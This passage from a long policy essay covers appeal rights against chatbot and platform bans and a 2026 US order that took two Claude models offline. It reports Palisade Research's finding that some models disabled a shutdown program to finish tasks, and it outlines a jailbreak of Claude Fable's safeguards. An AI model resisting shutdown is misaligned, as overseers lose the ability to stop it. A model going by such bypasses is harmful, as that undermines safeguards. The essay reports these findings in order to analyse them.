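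The platform therefore stops considering one person's appeals for a while, whereas Valve refuses appeals from anyone with a VAC ban. The recitals let platforms take stricter measures against serious crimes such as sharing child sexual abuse material, but also state that "redress should always be open." Under these rules, a father in Mark's position could contest his ban even if Google had accused him of such a crime.

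Article 23 does little against a skilled attacker. Someone who files one convincing false appeal under each of ten names is not a frequent complainant under any of them, and a chatbot can write an appeal that no layperson would dismiss at a glance. The rule reduces the number of worthless complaints but doesn't help reviewers detect convincing false ones.

Platforms often use this power. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and found about 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints. YouTube made about 1.52 million of them but reported only about 7 million complaints. Even if every complaint had come from someone it suspended, that would average fewer than five per suspension. YouTube therefore seems to have a low threshold for "frequently", though it may count complaints and suspensions differently.

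The right to complain also depends on the reason for the ban. Articles 17 and 20 apply when a company acts because information a user provided was illegal or broke the company's terms. AI companies also ban people over suspicious logins and unsupported countries, which are arguably different grounds. Those users might have no right to complain under the Act even if the rest of it applied to chatbots.

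### Why a private chat fits poorly

A service counts as an online platform only if it makes information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Email and private messaging don't count, and an ordinary chat with Claude or ChatGPT is at least as private. But the company stores the conversation for the user, which looks like hosting, so a banned user may have a right to be told the reasons for the ban but not to a complaint system. If users can publish their own custom chatbots for anyone to find, that part of the service looks more like a platform. The Act applies only to the parts of a service that fit its definitions, so it can cover only part of what a user does with one account.

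Refusals are even harder to fit under the Act than bans. When a model declines to answer a toxicologist's question, it doesn't remove anything the toxicologist has posted or close the account. A lawyer might argue that the company has suspended the service "in part", which the Act does mention, but lawmakers probably weren't thinking of a single unanswered question.

*Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out that the Act sorts services into three types, by whether they transmit, temporarily copy or host information, but never assigns search engines to any of these types. If search engines aren't hosting services, even the duty to give reasons may not apply to them.

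The EU now treats ChatGPT as a search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that on August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the Commission placed under the Act's strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

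OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will have to submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data, and assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights. None of these duties gives users a right of appeal. Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms, so ChatGPT's designation as a search engine does not by itself entitle a banned user to appeal. An auditor or regulator might still ask whether wrongful bans threaten users' rights.

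It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. In a statement reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI described only "ChatGPT search" as a search service under the Act. Before the designation, the legal scholar Joan Barata said in Tech Policy Press's *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features could strictly count as search.

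OpenAI's reports under the Act cover more than search. The report for 2024 included accounts that OpenAI had closed for content-related violations. OpenAI's 2025 report cited Article 24(1), which applies only to online platforms. The company may accept that part of ChatGPT is an online platform, or it may be reporting more than it has to.

Anthropic takes a narrow view of its duties under the EU Digital Services Act. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. For those features, Anthropic reports what its detection systems found, which web links its search provider blocked at its direction, its enforcement, and how it handled complaints. It describes Claude's safety training separately, as a protection that also applies to parts of the service outside the Act, so the report doesn't count how often Claude refuses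 Europeans. Anthropic also notes that the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude.

### How the appeals have turned out

Most of the evidence on whether these rights work comes from social media. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports how often platforms reversed their own decisions and how often outside bodies disagreed with the platforms. Maynard's totals cover a shorter period. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, also publishes its own results. Some of the figures in these sources overlap.

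| Who decided | Period | Decisions | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on users' complaints (European Commission) | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms, on users' complaints (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Outside bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok (European Commission) | January–June 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
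| Outside bodies, on very large platforms (Maynard) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, without the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 7,378 | All, by default |

The last two rows probably explain why the 85% is so high. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may decide for the user without judging the case. It did so in 72% of its decisions. Counting these defaults as overturned decisions would raise its own overturn rate from 59% to 88%, so the 85% probably includes many cases that nobody judged.

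Defaults were most common in disputes over suspended accounts. The Appeals Centre received more than 5,000 of these that it could accept, but saw enough material to decide fewer than 150. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Some platforms told the Appeals Centre that they couldn't find the content, and others sent material of little use, such as the user's profile text.

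In the suspension cases it could examine, the Appeals Centre disagreed with the platform 35% of the time. If those cases were typical, about 1,600 of the 4,600 Meta users were wrongly banned. But the platforms chose which cases to send and may have sent the ones they expected to win. The cases they didn't send could include more mistakes, or many offenders whose content Meta had already deleted.

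A default decision often changes nothing for the user, because the platform can ignore it. The Appeals Centre regularly hears from frustrated people who won but still have no account. Platforms sometimes comply. TikTok followed the Appeals Centre's recommendation on a Romanian user suspended for alleged hate speech, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the photographer filed the dispute. The Act requires platforms to publish the share of decisions they carry out, but the Appeals Centre doesn't receive consistent information about compliance.

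The Appeals Centre also hears from people who want content removed. Their disputes made up 39% of those it could accept, and it disagreed with the platform in 63% of the removal cases it reviewed. Three civil society groups brought over 1,000 such cases and won more than two-thirds of them, but the Appeals Centre knew of only a handful in which the platform had then acted. Appeals can therefore expose false negatives as well as false positives.

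Very few users take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Some users may not know the option exists, because platforms have made no progress in telling them about it, according to the Appeals Centre. The Appeals Centre takes an average of 65 days to decide a dispute.

The Appeals Centre doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Users with those disputes must find another certified body or go to court. An outside body for AI bans would also have to decide whether to accept cases about weapons research. Its staff would have to read the conversations that led to the ban, which might contain dangerous instructions or confidential details of a client's security flaws. It could handle ordinary bans first and use vetted specialists for the rest.

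### Why individuals should have a right to contest

Lawmakers could have relied on audits and fines alone. Kaminski and Urban argue for also giving individual users a right to appeal, drawing on due process, the tradition of fair procedure in US law. That tradition values a hearing because it can correct mistakes and because it treats the person affected with respect.

Kaminski and Urban classify contestation rights by whether they consist of precise rules or a broad standard, and by whether they offer only a procedure or also define what the person is entitled to. The DSA has some precise rules, such as giving users six months to complain for free. But it mostly gives users a procedure, since the platform still writes the terms that decide who wins. According to the Commission, platforms based 99% of their moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 on their own terms instead of the law.

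A platform must consider users' fundamental rights when it applies its terms, so a reviewer has some room to question a harsh decision. Beyond that, a fairly conducted appeal can still fail because the rule itself is too broad. The toxicologist would have this problem with Fable even if Anthropic had to hear appeals against every block.

Campaigners had asked for similar procedures before the EU required them. In 2018, a group of civil society organizations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles on content moderation, which they expanded in 2021. The principles call on companies to publish their enforcement numbers, notify affected users and offer a timely appeal. As in the DSA, companies may not have to notify users about spam removals.

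The principles call for appeals to be heard by a person or panel that took no part in the first decision, which Article 20 of the Act does not explicitly require. They also call for users to be able to submit new information that the reviewer will consider. But the principles are voluntary, and companies can endorse them without following them closely. Meta endorsed the original version, but one user told the Oversight Board that Meta's appeal button gave them no way to add new information.

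#### Whether reviewers just approve the first decision

Critics object that a legal right to review may not help users, because a tired moderator may approve whatever the software decided. The company can then report that a human was involved.

Platforms together reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed in the Act's first two years, so they are clearly not upholding every decision automatically. In Maynard's totals, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users complained about, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Sellers may often win by fixing a faulty listing, which would be recourse rather than the correction of a mistake. YouTube's low rate alone doesn't prove that its reviewers are careless, because its first decisions may have been good.

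A high rate also doesn't prove that a person read the complaint. A platform could save money by automatically restoring harmless posts whenever someone objects, while giving banned users no real review. The reported totals combine post removals and account bans, although wrongly closing an account usually harms its owner far more than removing one post.

The outside decisions are a better test because the reviewer doesn't work for the platform. When the Appeals Centre saw the content that platforms had removed, it disagreed with the removal 52% of the time. That figure isn't the error rate of internal review, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist and some of them never complained to the platform first. But it suggests that platforms didn't carefully review the complaints they did receive. A regulator could get a clearer answer by sending a random sample of rejected complaints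 to an outside body and requiring the platform to supply the content.

These figures also come from services where most mistakes are not catastrophic. If a platform wrongly restores an insulting post, it can remove the post again the next day. A high reversal rate on TikTok is therefore a poor guide to how many appeals an AI company should grant to people it suspects of planning a cyberattack.

### What data protection law and the AI Act add

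The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, fills some of the gaps. Article 22 limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can make such decisions if, for example, its contract with the person requires them, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. These rights don't depend on whether the company runs a platform, how many staff it has or whether the ban was about content, so they could help someone banned over a suspicious login.

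But the effect has to be serious. Losing a Google account that holds years of email might qualify, while losing a spare chatbot account probably would not. The company can also avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber's human checks on drivers it had removed for alleged fraud were little more than symbolic, and treated the removals as automated decisions. Users can cite this ruling to challenge a token review, although they may have to sue to find out what the reviewer did.

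The EU's AI Act adds less. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a serious decision about them, such as in hiring or lending. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include deciding who may use a chatbot. Under Article 85, anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator, but the regulator doesn't have to decide whether that person should get an account back.

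## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to keep both models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off everyone's access to both. European complaint rights apply to decisions that a company makes for itself, but here Anthropic had to carry out a decision made by the US government.

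### A phone call, a letter and a shutdown

The dispute began when the government learned of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Both models were still online when a letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

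The government issued the order in a letter, which Anthropic described the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. *The Off Switch*, a commentary by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, wrongly says that Anthropic received verbal notice and that there was "no written order". The mistake probably arose because the government first made its demand by phone and gave Anthropic its evidence only verbally.

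Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its main demand, as quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of a Bloomberg story, was that Anthropic apply for a license before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, gave no reason for the restriction and set no end date.

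In export law, a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered a student on a visa in Boston as well as an engineer in Toronto. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. American users could lawfully have kept their access, but Anthropic had never collected the information needed to identify them. Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that this privacy-friendly choice made the shutdown much wider.

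### What each side knew about the bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and his former AI czar, gave the government's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he wrote that a trusted partner had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw Fable. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that senior officials called the export controls a last resort.

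Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. On June 12, it said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026), added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration.

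These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report added little danger, since an attacker could get them elsewhere. They are weaker evidence that the technique itself added little danger, because a prompt that gets Fable to do one blocked task might also get it to do a worse one that the short report doesn't include. Anthropic says the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, within the safety margin where its classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. Almost two weeks after the models went offline, the government had still not publicly explained its concern, so outsiders had to rely mainly on Anthropic's description of the evidence.

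According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tried Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But a safeguard can be very strong and still have one serious gap, so their opinion doesn't settle whether this gap was serious.

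The two sides also disagreed about how much a bypass should matter. Anthropic believes no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first, according to Anthropic's own tests. Nobody had agreed on any such scale in June, so neither Lutnick nor Anthropic had an accepted threshold to cite.

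### How access returned

Mythos 5, the more powerful model, came back first, for a small group of organizations. On June 26, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the license requirement for giving Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* that the permission also covered those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable on July 1, after about 18 days offline.

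Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Programmers who had done nothing wrong lost Fable for 18 days and then got back a version that interrupted them more often.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, Anthropic could obey a similar order without cutting off Americans. Foreign users would still lose access, and fewer Americans would complain alongside them.

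Anthropic strengthened the safeguard and made commitments before the controls were lifted, so lifting them doesn't show that the original order was a mistake. Anthropic got its models back by making these changes, much as a user gets past a refusal by rewording the question. Freiesleben and colleagues call this recourse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce".

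### Whether using a chatbot counts as an export

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which sensitive goods and technologies need an export license. It can publish a general rule or send one company a private "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but the department had never used one this broad.

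The regulation that Lutnick cited is much narrower than his order. As quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security, it allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order applied to citizens of every foreign country. A license was also unlikely, because the Bureau reviews applications under this regulation with a presumption of denial.

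Lutnick also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked him whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that goes with that power. They also requested the evidence of a military intelligence risk, and asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem and what would end the restriction (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

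More basically, answering a prompt may not be an export. The law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but only if someone "releases" the technology. A Fable user never receives the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay compares using Fable to cloud computing, which the Bureau has treated as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on millions of answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules don't count handing over the program as this kind of export.

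Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order's legal basis plausible on its face but doubts that this basis covers all remote use. He notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered them. Individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build a controlled item, such as an attack tool. That theory would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would support banning the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

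### What Anthropic could challenge, and what users could not

Anthropic could have appealed inside the Commerce Department. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary, who must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons. That decision is final. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. The Under Secretary would have been reviewing a letter signed by their own boss, the Secretary.

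Courts offer little more. A company can normally ask a federal court to overturn an agency's decision that is arbitrary or misreads the law, but the U.S. Code's *Sec. 4821* (2024) exempts export controls from that kind of review. A company can still claim that the agency went plainly beyond its powers, but such claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, a textile company in China's Xinjiang region challenged export restrictions that the department had imposed over alleged forced labor. Judge Katsas (2022), writing for a federal appeals court, repeated an earlier description of these claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and ruled that the company was unlikely to succeed.

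Under that standard, the agency must have violated a clear and specific command; an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts isn't enough. Courts are even more reluctant to intervene when national security is involved. Anthropic could therefore have had the better argument about the word "release" and still lost. It might have done better with a constitutional claim, which the Changji ruling did not decide. Anthropic chose to negotiate, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in its position may also get faster results that way. Negotiation ended the shutdown sooner than most lawsuits would have, but a company with no realistic alternative can't easily refuse what the government asks.

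Users had no established procedure. Complaining to Anthropic was pointless because the company could not restore access without risking penalties. A user could have tried the department's appeals process, but Lutnick had sent the order to Anthropic, and users could not read it until June 16. An appeal would have been harder still for an American, because the order did not forbid Americans to use Fable. They lost access because of how Anthropic had to comply.

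One customer, Legion LegalTech, went to court anyway. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its platform on Fable and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. A week later the government lifted the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted without a ruling on whether a customer can bring such a case.

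The Supreme Court's decision in *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980) suggests that customers would struggle to establish a constitutional right to a hearing. In that case, federal and state agencies decided to stop paying for care at a nursing home that no longer met their standards. Residents who faced having to move wanted a hearing first. The Court held that they had no constitutional right to one, because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. Claude's customers were in much the same position, with less at stake than a frail person losing a home. Legion's Canadian developers were a direct target of the order, but foreign citizens outside the United States generally have no rights under the US Constitution.

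### Shutting down first and holding the hearing later

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court set out how to decide what process a person is due. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits based on written records and argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and the likely value of more safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. It ruled against him, partly because officials could judge the medical reports behind the decision on paper and he could have a full hearing later and recover any missed payments.

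Anthropic's interest in June was large. The order took its two newest models offline, one of them available to hundreds of millions of people, while the company was preparing to go public. Unlike Eldridge, Anthropic could not expect back payment if the government turned out to be wrong.

The risk of a mistake was also high. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence for its technical claim, which Anthropic disputed after reviewing what it believed was the underlying report. An independent laboratory could have given the same code to several other models and found out within a few days whether Fable had done anything special. As in Eldridge's case, an exchange of documents would probably have been enough, without witnesses or cross-examination, provided that each side could see the other's.

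However, the government had an interest in preventing cyberattacks, which could begin within hours if criminals learned the technique. The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in such emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse had gone bad and demanded that the warehouse hand them over to be destroyed without a hearing. The Court allowed this because rotten food could make people sick before a hearing was held. The owner could sue afterward, and if the food had not gone bad, the city's decision would not protect the officials.

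This supports a short shutdown of Fable. Suppose an independent test would take two days. Testing before the shutdown would give attackers two more days to use the bypass if the danger is real, while testing afterward would leave users without the model for two days if it is not. Two days is far less than the 18 users actually lost, so a prompt hearing after the shutdown would have prevented almost 90% of the unnecessary loss without leaving a dangerous model online in the meantime.

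The comparison with spoiled poultry fails in several respects. An inspector can see and smell that meat is rotten, and nobody benefits from eating it. A model that finds software flaws is useful to defenders, and whether one bypass makes it too dangerous is a matter of judgment. The Court accepted the poultry seizure because the warehouse owner could sue later and have a court look at the facts afresh, but export control law gives a company almost no such opportunity. The June order was milder in one way, because Anthropic could switch its models back on, whereas Chicago wanted to destroy the poultry.

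The order was also poorly suited to the emergency. Its terms allowed an American criminal to use Fable but barred the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models. The order also covered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to vetted partners. A hole in Fable's safeguards was no evidence that those partners had become less trustworthy. Closing Fable to everyone until someone had checked or fixed the bypass would have addressed the reported danger more directly.

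A 2014 ruling is closer to Anthropic's situation. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment*, a Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon, and the president ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. A federal appeals court held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it and a chance to respond. By that standard, a letter with no reasons looks inadequate unless all the evidence was classified, which seems unlikely because the report came from researchers at a private company.

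The government could answer that Ralls already owned the projects, whereas nobody has a guaranteed right to sell things abroad. The Supreme Court said something similar about foreign trade in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a dispute over imported tea. The argument is fairly strong for Anthropic's foreign sales but weaker for customers inside the United States, where the order affected far more than cross-border trade.

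### Proposals on who may block a model

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay supporting such a power, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The company called for a process set by law and "grounded in technical facts". By December 2026, Congress had several proposals for such a process, but none had become law.

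Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of these bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's own bill in October, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

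| Proposal | Who could block a model | Other important features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | The government | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | The government, by withholding approval before release | Advanced models need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures would start after 18 months |
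| Anthropic's leaked bill | A court, if the government shows an imminent catastrophic risk | Evaluators need no license; overrides some state laws |

Requiring approval before release, as Schiff proposes, would spare customers the shock that Legion suffered, since nobody can build a business on a model that isn't available yet. It would also put the burden on the company, because any delay keeps the model off the market. But approval can't prevent every emergency. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, yet the government received Amazon's report within three days of the launch. A regulator would also need some power to act after release.

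How much a company could contest would depend on what the final law said about court review. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the export control statute exempts decisions made under it. If Congress gave Commerce a new power to block models without that exemption, a judge could ask whether the regulator had considered the evidence and explained its decision. Anthropic would have had a much better case in June under those rules. A customer might also be able to sue, but would have to convince the judge that Congress meant to protect customers' interests.

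Under Anthropic's draft bill, the argument would take place before the block. With evidence like that in Amazon's report, the government would probably have failed to justify the block, because it is hard to call a risk catastrophic when eight other models can produce the same output. Safety advocates criticized the bill as weaker than the main one already in Congress. Their concern is understandable because a danger that builds up over months may not look imminent until it is too late to stop. The government may also lack the evidence it needs, because the developer knows most about its model. Placing evaluators inside companies, as the SAFE AI draft would, could help.

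Going to court need not take long. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in an emergency they can do so before hearing from the other side. An order issued that way normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A law could use the same approach for AI models. The government could get a model shut down quickly by showing a judge some evidence, but would then have to make its full case within two weeks or let the model return. This would keep most of the speed of the June order and add the deadline it lacked.

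### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An order that takes a model offline for weeks needs more justification than one that pauses a single task. If a person notices an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files or sending messages) doing something odd, the safest response is to stop it immediately and investigate afterward. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. A draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September would require its models to accept being shut down and rank human control above finishing the job (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026).

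Mistaken stops waste little time if the agent saves its progress. If people stop agents 1,000 times, and 990 of those stops are unnecessary and waste ten minutes each, the total loss is 165 hours. The stops are still worthwhile if the ten necessary ones each prevent damage that would take more than 16.5 hours to repair, and repairing one deleted database could easily take longer than that. The user can also restart the agent once someone has checked it, so refusing to hear objections for those ten minutes takes very little away from the user.

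Letting the agent argue first would defeat the purpose of stopping it. An agent that has misunderstood its task will argue from the same misunderstanding, and one that a hacker has taken over may argue well. The stop also shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and then warned them that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown program to finish their tasks, and in certain setups they did so even after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Those models are no longer current, but the result is a good reason to put the off switch in separate software that the agent can't change.

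Some work can't simply resume after a shutdown. An agent stopped halfway through transferring a company's records may leave them in two incompatible versions, and one stopped while repairing a server during an attack may leave it exposed. Developers can reduce the problem by dividing tasks into steps that the software either completes or undoes. They also need to control who can order a shutdown, since an attacker would want to switch off a defender's agent.

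### When users got GPT-4o back

Users have sometimes reversed a shutdown by protesting. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were upset, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It removed the model again in February 2026, this time with notice.

Huiqian Lai (2026) studied the protest in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, using 1,482 social media posts. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, while others had become attached to it as a companion. Legion's complaint about Fable was of the first kind, because its business depended on the model. Lai also found that being denied a choice helped turn private disappointment into a collective campaign in which people spoke of their rights.

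Lai's study explains why users objected, but not why OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Safety seems to have been a minor reason at most. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better replacement that would save people from choosing among models, and in early 2026 it justified the final removal by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company did have a safety concern about GPT-4o, having withdrawn an update in April 2025 that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some families later sued, alleging that the chatbot had contributed to relatives' suicides. But if OpenAI had removed the model as an urgent danger, it probably would not have restored it within days.

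Protest was a reasonable way to settle a decision about convenience and cost, because users know better than OpenAI how much they value an old model. It would be a poor way to settle a decision about safety, because the people most harmed by a chatbot that encourages unhealthy dependence may be among those who campaign hardest to keep it. The size of the campaign is therefore no evidence that the model is safe. Users' attachment is still a reason to withdraw the model carefully. OpenAI could give them several weeks' notice and help them save their conversations. That would be impossible in an emergency like the one the government claimed in June, but it is easy when a company is retiring an old product.
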